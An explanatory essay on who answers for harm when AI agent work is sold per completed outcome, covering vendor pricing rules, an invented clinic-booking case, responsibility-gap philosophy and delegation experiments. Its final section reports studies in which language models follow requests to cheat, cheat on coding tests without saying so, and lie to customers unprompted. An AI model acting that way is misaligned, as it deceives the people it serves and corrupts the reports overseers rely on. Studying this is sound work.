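# Who answers for harm when AI work is sold as a finished outcome

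## How AI work is sold as a finished outcome, and who is in the chain

Under outcome-based pricing, a software customer pays for completed work, such as a resolved complaint, a booked appointment or a closed set of accounts, rather than for access to the program. This pricing has spread since 2023 along with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking steps themselves, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or moving a reservation. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under that other's control, and software does not become one because a vendor uses the word. When a clerk makes a costly mistake with ordinary software, the clerk's employer usually has to answer for it. When a business instead buys the finished work from another company, it is less clear who pays the person harmed.

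A tool sale gives the customer access to software, which they use to do the work. In an outcome sale, the customer pays for completed work and does not direct how the AI does it.

### From seats to results

Business software companies have long charged by the seat, a monthly fee for each employee with a login. AI agents reduce that revenue, because a better agent means fewer employees logging in. Intercom, a customer-service software company, faced this problem with its agent Fin. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says a customer with 1,000 service staff might end up needing 200 seats. Intercom then considered charging for each conversation, but in early 2023 customers balked at paying for something that might not work. It settled on 99 cents per resolved case and lost money at first. *Outcome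 Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the company expected each resolution to cost it $1.21.

Other companies followed but kept the older pricing models. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists seats at $125 per user per month, usage at 10 cents per action or $2 per conversation, and results at $2 per resolution. In April 2026, HubSpot moved its customer-service agent from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. According to Tutova (2026), Zendesk, another customer-service company, introduced a plan in November 2026 with unlimited seats and charges starting at 99 cents per resolved issue, but it still sells its seat plans.

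In *Services*, a March 2026 essay for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, where he invests, Julien Bek predicts that the next trillion-dollar company will be a software company that looks like a services firm. A business might spend $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on the accountant who closes the books, so a seller that closes the books itself can go after the larger sum. Bek calls the tool a "copilot" and the finished work an "autopilot". Harvey, which sells to law firms, is a copilot, while Crosby, which sells a drafted non-disclosure agreement directly to the company that needs one, is an autopilot. Bek advises founders to begin with tasks that companies already outsource, since those customers are used to buying an outcome and only have to switch vendors.

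Bek's essay says that the customer for a copilot is the professional, and that professionals "take responsibility for the output". It doesn't say who takes responsibility for an autopilot's output. Bek does write that in routine legal work the buyer can trust the AI's output without deep legal expertise, but a buyer without that expertise is poorly placed to catch a mistake. Because Sequoia makes its money by backing companies like these, and Bek ends by inviting founders to get in touch, the essay is weak evidence of what customers buy, though it is good evidence of what sellers hope to sell.

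### What counts as resolved

Charging per result requires a rule for when the result has happened. Four sellers publish both the price and the rule, though Salesforce's formal definition comes from an interview by Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The revealing part of each rule is how it treats a customer who stops replying.

| Seller | Price per resolved case | When silence counts as a resolution | Source |
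|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | After 24 hours without a reply to Fin's last answer | Fin |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | $2.00 | After two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call, if the user gave no feedback and did not ask for a human | Martin |
| Zendesk | $1.50 if bought in advance, otherwise $2.00 | After 72 hours, if an AI check of the conversation finds that it dealt with the issue | Tutova |
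| HubSpot | $0.50 | After 72 hours without a handoff to a human, if the agent shared a source or took an action | HubSpot |

So a vendor can charge for a conversation even if the customer leaves annoyed. Fin's billing page says that a frustrated customer who leaves without asking for more help counts as an "assumed resolution", unless the software detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Fin's marketing piece *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, however, tells readers that Fin counts only issues "confirmed solved". Martin asked Salesforce about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. "We have no visibility into why or what they do next," an executive replied. A buyer who disputes a charge can get transcripts showing that Salesforce applied its rules correctly, but that doesn't show that the agent's answers were correct.

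Zendesk's check is the strictest of the four, but it relies on a language model to judge the text of the conversation, so a confident wrong answer that the customer believed could well pass. These rules give a seller a workable trigger for an invoice, but they mostly detect that a customer stopped asking, which also happens when the customer believes a false answer. Some sellers, including Sierra and Decagon, publish no standard definition and negotiate one in each contract, according to CX Foundation (2026).

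### How common it is

Most customers still don't buy AI work as a finished outcome. *Outcome-based software pricing*, by the consultancy AlixPartners, examined 65 large software companies and AI-native competitors and found that only four, all in customer service, had moved entirely to outcome pricing. At 53 of the 65, the customer pays whether or not the software delivers. Bain's *AI Pricing* reports that about 10% of AI-native companies and older software companies that have added a charge for AI rely on outcome-based charges.

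Surveys in which companies describe themselves produce higher numbers than the AlixPartners count. Rike and Buchanan cite 23%, from a 2026 survey of AI builders by the investment firm ICONIQ. Nalpeiron's *How do B2B software companies price their AI features* (2026) reports 44%, but respondents could choose several answers and the category included "value-based" prices. The AlixPartners count is the better guide to pure outcome pricing, because it sorts companies by who bears the loss when the software fails. Growth Unhinged (2026), a newsletter on software pricing, surveyed more than 230 companies and found that the most common model, at 37%, was a hybrid, such as a seat fee with AI usage charged on top.

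### Price, control and promise

A lawyer can infer less from the pricing model than its name suggests, because a seller can do any one of three things without the other two: charge by result, take over control of the work, or promise that the result will be right.

Fin's buyers pay by result and keep a good deal of control. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the buyer configures the procedures Fin follows, the rules for handing a conversation to a person, and the criteria for a promising sales lead, and pays $9.99 for each lead that meets them. Zendesk's new plan is even further from Bek's autopilot. It charges for an issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both" (quoted by Tutova), so a buyer can owe the outcome price for a case that its own employee closed.

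A buyer can also hand over control without paying by result. According to Growth Unhinged, Decagon lets customers choose between paying per conversation and paying per resolution. That choice changes the invoice but need not change how the software handles a caller. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) offers a better measure of control. It distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the AI. A buyer has handed over control to the extent that it sets the goal and leaves the means to the seller's system. Courts have long asked a similar question about independent contractors, who are hired to produce a result and control how they do the work.

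A promise of a result is the rarest of these arrangements. Bain's example is Riskified, which screens online payments for fraud. It takes a percentage of each order it approves and in return covers the merchant for chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a cardholder disputes them. In the Stripe interview, O'Reilly said of Fin, "We now carry a lot of the risk", but the risk O'Reilly went on to describe was lower revenue. Under the pricing alone, Intercom risks 99 cents on any single bad answer, and anything beyond that depends on the other terms of the contract.

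### Who is in the chain

Reed and colleagues trace an AI system through four parties. A developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it for a particular use, a user generates output with it, and a recipient experiences the result without having helped produce it. An outcome sale has four matching parties. The model developer trains the underlying model and licenses it. The outcome seller runs the AI and delivers the completed work. The buyer is a business that purchases the outcome, usually to serve its own customers. The third party is a person who is harmed and has no contract with the outcome seller or the model developer.

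The buyer of an AI tool is also its user, the one who runs the system. When the outcome is sold instead, the seller takes over most of that role. The buyer becomes more like the recipient, although it still chose the seller and usually supplied the information the AI works from.

Each party also knows something the others do not. Developers know their model's failure modes but cannot see how customers will use it. Deployers customise the model for the setting where the harm happens, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own business but may not know about flaws further up the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who puts the whole burden on one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are writing about regulatory duties, not damages, but a court deciding who should have prevented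 a harm faces the same problem.

The chain can have fewer than four parties, and it can change without any action by the buyer. In August 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun offering outcome pricing to some major customers, which makes one company both model developer and outcome seller. Zendesk builds on models from OpenAI and others, and OpenAI describes it as able to evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours, so a buyer that tested such a service in March may be relying on a different model in April.

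### The clinic example

In an invented case, a group of clinics pays a company $2 for each completed booking. The company's AI agent, which runs on a licensed model, deals with the patients, and the clinic group does not direct how it does so. The agent completes 50,000 bookings a year, so the clinic group pays $100,000 a year. Then one of three things goes wrong.

| | What the agent does | Who loses | Loss |
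|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | Gives a patient wrong instructions before an operation, which lead to an injury | The patient | $1,000,000 |
| Harm B | Deletes the clinic group's booking database | The clinic group | $400,000 |
| Harm C | Wrongly tells 1,000 patients that their insurance covers a procedure | The patients, $300 each | $300,000 |

Harm A alone equals ten years of fees. Payment by result offsets very little of it. If the seller waived its charge for every booking that went wrong, it would give up $2 for harm A and $2,000 for harm C. It might not give up even that, because the bookings did go through and a patient with clear but wrong instructions has no reason to complain in the chat. The mistake may be discovered only at the operation, long after a 72-hour window has closed.

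In the version of the case where the software is sold as a tool, the clinics' own receptionists use it and send the messages themselves. In either version, the AI may have erred because the seller tested it too little, because the model has a flaw that its developer knew about, or because the clinic group supplied an out-of-date list of insured procedures.

Most claims for money here fall under contract law or tort law. Contract law enforces promises between the people who made them, so the clinic group can sue the seller under their contract over harm B. The patients in harms A and C never signed that contract and generally cannot sue under it. Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract, so a patient would use it to bring a claim against the seller or the model developer.

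The usual tort claim is negligence, in which the patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. What counts as reasonable depends heavily on which risks the defendant could foresee, and Reed and colleagues expect that test to become harder to apply as AI systems act in ways nobody predicted. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable even if it took every sensible precaution, as when a manufacturer's defective product injures someone.

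Harm C is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from bodily injury or property damage. Courts in England and the United States are much more reluctant to award damages for it in negligence than for an injury like the one in harm A.

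## What it would mean for accountability to thin out

After harm A, in which the booking agent's wrong instructions lead to an injury, the patient may want an explanation, an admission of fault, and money from the clinic group. People use the word "accountability" for all three. A party is answerable if it owes the injured person an explanation of its conduct. It is blameworthy if it did wrong and has no good excuse. It is liable if the law requires it to pay compensation.

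The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the driver is blameless but still answerable. The child's parents can demand to hear what happened and what care he took, and he would wrong them again if he replied that the death had nothing to do with him. Liability does not always match blame or answerability. Strict liability can fall on a blameless manufacturer, while a careless company may owe nothing because the victim cannot prove what caused the injury.

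### Four ways accountability can fail

A liability gap is a harm that no one is legally liable for. Misplaced liability falls on a party who could not have prevented the harm. Uncollectable liability exists in law, but the liable party cannot or need not pay in full. Diluted care means each party takes weaker precautions because it expects another to answer for any harm. In the clinic example, any one of these can occur without the other three.

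| Failure | Version of the clinic example | Does the victim get the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability gap | Harm C: everyone took reasonable care, the court awards nothing for lost money, and no other claim fits | No |
| Misplaced liability | Harm A: the clinic group pays for an error in the seller's software that it had no means of detecting | Yes |
| Uncollectable liability | Harm A: the seller owes $1,000,000 but has $150,000 and no insurance | In part |
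| Diluted care | Harm A: the clinic group and the seller each assume that the other checks the instructions, and their insurers pay afterwards | Yes |

A buyer may also be unable to recover its full loss from a seller that has plenty of money. If the contract limits what the seller owes to one year's fees, the clinic group recovers $100,000 of the $400,000 it lost in harm B.

A rule that fixes one failure can leave the others in place or make them worse. If courts made the clinic group pay for every injury, no patient would face a liability gap. But the clinic group cannot rewrite the seller's instructions, so later patients would be safer only if it could push the seller to improve or switch to a better one. Compulsory insurance would protect patients when the seller has no money to compensate them, but each company could still assume that the other one checks.

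All of these failures can also happen without outcome sales. If the clinics' receptionists had sent the wrong instructions themselves, after reasonable checks, the patient might also have had no claim in negligence. Outcome sales thin out accountability only if the patient would have been better able to hold someone responsible when the receptionists did the work.

Diluted care is the hardest of the four to detect, because courts hear only about the cases that went wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) argue that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to be attentive and skilful. They do not test this claim, but other researchers have run experiments on how people behave when they delegate.

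### The thinning argument

The case that outcome sales thin out accountability removes the possible defendants one at a time:

1. The buyer no longer sees or directs the work (see *Whether the seller or the software counts as the buyer's agent*).
2. So the buyer does not answer for it (see *When the buyer still answers for work it has handed over*).
3. The seller's contract limits what the seller owes (see *What the seller promises the buyer, and what it disclaims*).
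4. The law of defective products does not reach services (see *Whether a finished outcome is a product or a service*).
5. The model developer is too remote from the harm (see *Several parties at fault: proof, shares and the ability to pay*).
6. Software cannot answer for itself (see *Whether the seller or the software counts as the buyer's agent*).

Therefore the third party has no one to hold to account.

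The steps about the buyer depend on what the buyer cannot know. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using AI may be unaware of a risk that arose further up the supply chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Some suppliers do not know they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when the parts work together. Suppose a clinic moves an operation from the afternoon to the morning, the seller's software records the new time, and the model repeats the fasting instructions for the old one. The clinic's data, the seller's software and the developer's model might each have passed its own tests.

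*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses a copyright example to describe how the remaining defendants drop out. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because software is not a legal person. The user's request was too general to count as an act of copying. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses, but that defence belongs to copyright law and would not help a developer whose model contributed to an injury. The example also involves no company that promised to deliver the finished report, whereas an outcome sale always does.

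Lawyers have raised a similar difficulty about vicarious liability, which is liability for a wrong done by someone else, such as an employee. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, an essay the law firm wrote with the chief legal officer of the technology investor SoftBank, argues that the doctrine reaches a "dead end" with an autonomous AI agent because a human must be primarily responsible before liability can pass up to an employer. The essay cites no cases for this. Even if it is right, a patient could still claim that the seller itself was careless in testing or monitoring the agent, just as a patient could sue a clinic that kept using a faulty telephone line.

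That claim shows a gap in the argument, because nothing in the six premises prevents the patient from suing the outcome seller for the seller's own negligence. The limit in the seller's contract binds only the clinic group, which signed it. The limit matters in harm B, where the clinic group is the victim, and in harm A if the clinic group pays the patient and then tries to recover the money from the seller. Contracts can also leave out harm to third parties such as patients, as Clifford Chance notes of Japan's model contracts for AI suppliers and their clients.

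The argument also needs the premise that the patient cannot show the seller was careless. Mukherjee and Chang support this premise by arguing that an AI agent's independence obscures what the people behind it could foresee. They propose addressing this difficulty by having courts examine features such as the agent's safety design for evidence of the care its makers took. Whether the patient has someone to sue therefore depends a good deal on what the seller recorded about its testing and whether the patient's lawyers can obtain those records.

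### Many hands

Political scientists worried about the same loss of responsibility, in the form of blame, long before anyone sold AI by the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it "the problem of many hands" because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Officials can offer two kinds of excuse, one for each condition of responsibility. They can deny having caused the outcome, or they can plead ignorance or compulsion.

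Thompson thinks these excuses work less often than officials suppose. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he advises investigators to describe the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm" of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people skipped particular precautions on the well. An executive also cannot escape responsibility by saying that no one could have foreseen what a certain subordinate would do, because some faults are common enough in organisations that a competent executive should expect and guard against them.

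The clinic group's manager signed the contract for completed bookings and never saw the instructions that hurt the patient. The manager contributed to the harm by hiring the seller, and nobody forced the choice, so the only excuse left is ignorance. On Thompson's view, ignorance of that one message excuses very little. AI agents are known to give wrong information, so the manager should have expected some errors and taken reasonable steps to catch them. But Thompson has in mind executives who can give orders to their subordinates, and this manager cannot give orders to the seller's engineers. The manager controlled the choice of seller, the terms of the contract, and whether the agent should give medical instructions at all.

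Thompson concedes that the harm may exceed the sum of what individuals did, even when investigators have blamed everyone they can. Thompson expected the total legal liability for the oil spill to be less than the damage it caused. The law avoids part of this difficulty by letting a victim sue a company without first identifying the employee at fault. That helps most when everyone involved works for one company. Selling an outcome moves the receptionists' part of the work to a second company, which relies on a model from a third, and each company has a reason to blame the others.

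Thompson's remedy is to name people in advance who will watch for defects in the arrangement and take the blame if they fail to. These overseers need to be independent. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2007 financial crisis took their fees from the banks whose products they rated, and risked losing those clients if they gave bad ratings. An outcome seller that earns $2 for each completed booking faces a milder version of that conflict if it is also the only party checking whether the instructions were right. The clinic group could ask one of its own nurses to read a sample each week, though this would use up some of the savings that made the deal attractive.

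### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create a new problem, which dividing responsibility among people more carefully will not solve. He starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals give operators control by telling them what the machine will do. An operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for what it does within the limits the manual describes. Similarly, if a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

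A machine that keeps learning while it works has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The building's owner did not choose those settings either. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for what the lift did, because nobody had enough control over it. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

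The booking agent only partly fits this description. Its language model usually changes only when the developer or the seller replaces it, not after each patient, and they can test the replacement first. An agent's behaviour can still drift as it accumulates interactions, as Reed and colleagues note, citing other researchers, but the seller can check for drift too.

The larger question is how much a person has to foresee. Matthias rejects the idea that statistics could fill the gap. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not guarantee that this one will, and so does not help to assign responsibility. But in the case of the clinic's manager, statistics help a great deal. If the agent gives wrong instructions in one booking out of 10,000, the manager cannot know which patients will receive them, but can know that about five will each year. The manager can then decide to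 have a nurse confirm the instructions for every operation. Matthias is right that the manager could not have predicted this patient's injury, but that does not mean the manager had no control over the risk.

Matthias's lung-cancer example is harder to dismiss. A program reads biopsy images in places that have no senior pathologist, and Matthias points out that requiring an expert to check its results would be pointless, since a clinic with an expert would not need the program. Some buyers of outcomes are in the same position, such as a small company that buys finished contracts because it has no lawyer and so cannot review them. The clinic group employs nurses and surgeons who know the right instructions, so its manager can have the work checked, though doing so is expensive.

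### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, so the operators wrongly inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident. Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the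 speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation mishandled the stall that followed. News reports concentrated on the pilots and mentioned only later that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors.

If the clinics' receptionists used the AI as a tool, they would be in the operators' position. A receptionist who approved hundreds of messages a day and missed a wrong fasting time would be the obvious person to blame. An outcome sale takes receptionists out of that position, an advantage that is missing from the thinning argument.

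The blame might then move to the manager, but one of Elish's cases suggests that this depends on how much the manager could see. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to the months of inquiry before the accidents became widely known. A manager who receives only an invoice for completed bookings resembles those technicians. A manager with a dashboard and a contractual right to read every transcript appears to be in charge, although nobody at the clinic could read 50,000 transcripts a year. A right of review that no one can use in practice may therefore do more to attract blame than to prevent harm.

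Elish studies public blame rather than court judgments, so the cases do not show that judges make the same mistake. But Elish suggests that public blame can affect who goes to court, because people who believe an accident was their own fault may not bring a claim. For example, a patient who assumes they misread the fasting instructions may never ask to see what the agent wrote.

### Four gaps instead of one

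Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has gone wrong by treating responsibility as a single thing. They separate four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, people do something wrong but have a legitimate excuse, so no one is open to blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own or each other's conduct. The manager cannot tell the patient why the instructions were wrong, and perhaps the seller's staff cannot either.
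- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private contractor runs the system and won't disclose how it works. This would apply if the clinics belonged to a public health service.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people involved are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

None of the four gaps concerns compensation, so all of them could exist even if the patient receives the full $1,000,000. The gap in active responsibility is the closest to diluted care. It could easily arise at the clinic, because a manager who pays for finished bookings may sincerely believe that checking the instructions is now the seller's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would count that belief as part of the problem rather than an excuse for it.

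They also reject Matthias's dilemma as "fatalism". In their view, bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, though AI adds new ones by making systems harder to predict and explain. Their account fits the clinic example better, because the difficulty there comes as much from splitting the work between companies as from the software.

### Replies to the gap

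Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues against both the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, since both assume that technology has opened one. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) defends a more modest position: autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and a gap is not necessarily a problem. The manager's case partly supports the denial. The patient can ask why the manager chose this seller, what the manager asked about testing, and why nobody at the clinic read a sample of the messages. These are ordinary management questions, and their answers do not depend on how the model works.

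Others accept that gaps exist but are untroubled by some of them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome them. His argument concerns tragic choices, and giving a patient the correct fasting time is not one. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame, as long as engineers took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this is close to begging the question, because engineers have settled standards for bridges and nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. The clinic's manager would have no such standard for deciding whether five wrong instructions a year is acceptable. The manager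 could compare that number with how often the receptionists used to make the same mistake, but Simpson and Müller's test is stricter than matching them.

Kiener goes furthest in the other direction, and argues that AI produces too much responsibility. On this account, people are answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The manager contributed to the injury by hiring the seller, and someone who runs clinics has a duty to protect patients from wrong instructions before an operation. So the manager must answer to the patient, even after choosing the seller carefully. The manager need not explain the model's error, which they may never understand, but must explain what they did and why, and acknowledge that the clinic had a part in what happened.

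By the same test, the seller's engineers, its testers and the model developer's staff are answerable too. For Kiener this is a dilemma, because questioning all of these people is impractical and picking a few is arbitrary. But the choice is less arbitrary for a patient than for a philosopher, because the patient went to the clinic, has probably never heard of the seller, and has good reason to start with the people who were supposed to provide the care.

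Kiener suggests that if answerability worked in practice, there might be little need for blame. Answerability would not replace compensation, which Kiener deliberately treats separately. The patient could receive honest explanations from the clinic group, the seller and the developer, and still bear a $1,000,000 loss.

The remaining reply is that choosing to delegate is a reason to hold the manager responsible. The manager could have kept the receptionists but chose an AI service, and so should answer for the means chosen. Matthias accepts something like this for ordinary machines, where the operator takes on responsibility by switching the machine on. Reed and colleagues consider the same idea for AI and find a limit to it. A person's legal responsibility for their agents or machines depends on what that person could have foreseen and what precautions they took, so it does not cover everything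 the agents or machines do.

With that limit, the argument still applies to the manager, but because of the decision to delegate, not the wording of the message. A manager who compared prices but didn't ask how the seller tested its medical instructions is blameworthy for choosing carelessly, even though the error itself was invisible. If the manager asked for test results and had nurses keep handling the instructions for operations, but the seller ignored the arrangement, the manager is not blameworthy, though on Kiener's view still owes the patient an answer. Whether the clinic group must also pay is a legal question that depends on whether choosing a contractor carefully is enough to fulfil its duty to patients.

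## What experiments show about blame and care when people delegate

Since about 2010, economists have tested whether people behave more selfishly when they can pass a decision, and the blame for it, to someone else. They give volunteers small sums of money and let them make the decision themselves or hand it to another person or, in newer experiments, to a machine.

### Cheating through a machine

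*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent per point reported, up to 60 cents. Some participants reported the numbers themselves. The rest had a program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. One group wrote a rule for each face of the die. Another chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, partly inflated or all sixes. The third set only a goal, on a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

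| How the participant reported | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 152 | 205 | About 95% |
| Program following explicit rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Program trained on chosen examples | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Program given only a goal | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

Delegation was required in study 1 and optional in study 2, where about half of the people offered a program used it. The table counts only the people who used it. The two studies gave almost the same results.

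The people who set only a goal were in nearly the same position as an outcome buyer, who names the result and leaves the means to the seller's system. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier on the conscience because participants never had to spell out the lie. The clinic group's manager would probably refuse to instruct the system to tell patients that their insurance covers a procedure when it doesn't. Paying $2 for each completed booking feels different, although it can reward the system for sending the same message.

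The fall from 95% to 15% probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest and people turning the dial at random would have scored about 14%. The effect is real, since the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the numbers reported. The die game also offers no honest way to raise profit, and participants who turned the dial toward profit knew that. A booking agent can fill more appointments by answering faster or offering more times, so a manager who wants more bookings is not asking for lies. The game most closely resembles harm C, where a patient hesitates over the cost and a false answer about insurance completes the booking. It only weakly resembles harm A, since nobody earns anything from a wrong fasting time.

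In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more. In a second version of the game, the task was to declare income, and the tax went to the Red Cross. Participants intended the human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and the chatbot slightly less, 82.9%.

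Human agents and language models differed far more in obedience. Human agents earned a bonus for following instructions, yet they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. If a clinic told its receptionists to mislead patients, some would refuse. Replacing them with software removes that check, even if the clinic's intentions stay the same.

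Köbis and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones vary widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on five models given coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and almost always reported the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Only 27% of the cheating attempts came with a clear explanation to the user.

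That kind of cheating may matter more to an outcome sale than obedience does, because the seller gets paid when a test is met, such as 72 hours of silence, even if the model met it without doing the work. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment closer to customer service, in which an AI agent deals with a customer who is owed something. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had already shown that it knew the truth, and they found that some models lied without being told to. The customer was also a program, so it is unclear how many real customers would notice the lies. Buyers of finished work seldom pick the model, and on this evidence the seller's choice of model could matter more than the buyer's scruples.

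### Hiring someone to be unfair

The idea that people delegate to avoid responsibility comes from experiments without any AI. In Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), *Self-Interest through Delegation*, participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants didn't have to order agents to be stingy because they tended to choose the ones who gave least, according to a summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

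Köbis and colleagues found something similar when people could pick an agent based on its past die reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A clinic group that compares two sellers on price and completed bookings could similarly choose the less scrupulous one, perhaps without realising it.

Some selfish people choose not to delegate. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let participants either decide how much to give a recipient or delegate that decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Delegating is therefore a poor sign of bad motives, and any fall in giving under delegation depends partly on who delegates and to whom.

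In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame people escape by delegating a decision. In groups of four, one player could divide 20 points equally, or take 9, give 9 to a second player and leave the other two with 1 each. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the remaining two could then give up a point to take as many as seven points from the others. First players who chose the unfair split themselves received 4.27 punishment points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player received only 1.31 and the second player received 3.96.

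Only 17% of first players delegated when nobody could punish them, against 56% when someone could. Delegating also earned the most points, an average of 5.93 against 4.80 for the fair split. In a version with ten rounds, victims kept sparing the delegators even with practice, and the share of delegated choices rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

An intermediary can reduce punishment for a selfish act even without having a real choice. In a game from *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), a player could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a poorer recipient, or could take the money from an intermediary who would otherwise have passed it on. Observers punished players less for taking it from the intermediary, even when this left the intermediary with nothing to give. Coffman concludes that people judge an act by its direct results. On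 that view, signing a contract with a booking company looks harmless because the only direct result is a contract.

Blame depends partly on whether people delegate to a person or a device. Bartling and Fischbacher let some players delegate to a die with a known 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, the players drew 2.98 punishment points, more than twice as many as those who had delegated to a person. This matters for comparing outcome sales with tool sales, because a clinic group that runs the software itself can point only to a device, while one that buys finished bookings can point to a company. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, similarly reports that managers who acted directly on an AI's recommendations drew more blame than managers who relied on a human team using AI. The first group also felt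 more responsible and became less willing to make ethically doubtful decisions.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), however, found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports similar levels of punishment whether the adviser was human or AI. Experiments fairly consistently find that handing over a decision reduces blame, but they agree much less on whether delegating to a machine or to a person reduces it more.

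### How people divide blame along the chain

People who punish others in laboratory experiments see every move, but a patient usually sees only the clinic's name, and that may change who gets the blame. Fu, Bai and Gu (2026), in *Why Platforms Become Scapegoats*, studied 24,183 consumer complaints and ran four experiments on services that people buy through a platform. Customers blamed the platform for failures that an individual provider had caused. The study is not about AI, but a clinic group that books through an outside seller is in much the same position as the platform. In a vendor's survey of 155 American healthcare consumers, reported in Outsource Accelerator's *Healthcare consumers blame brands when AI gets it wrong, not the AI*, respondents blamed the healthcare brand over the AI vendor by more than 2.6 to 1. The sample is small and the company that ran the survey has something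 to sell, but the result agrees with the larger study.

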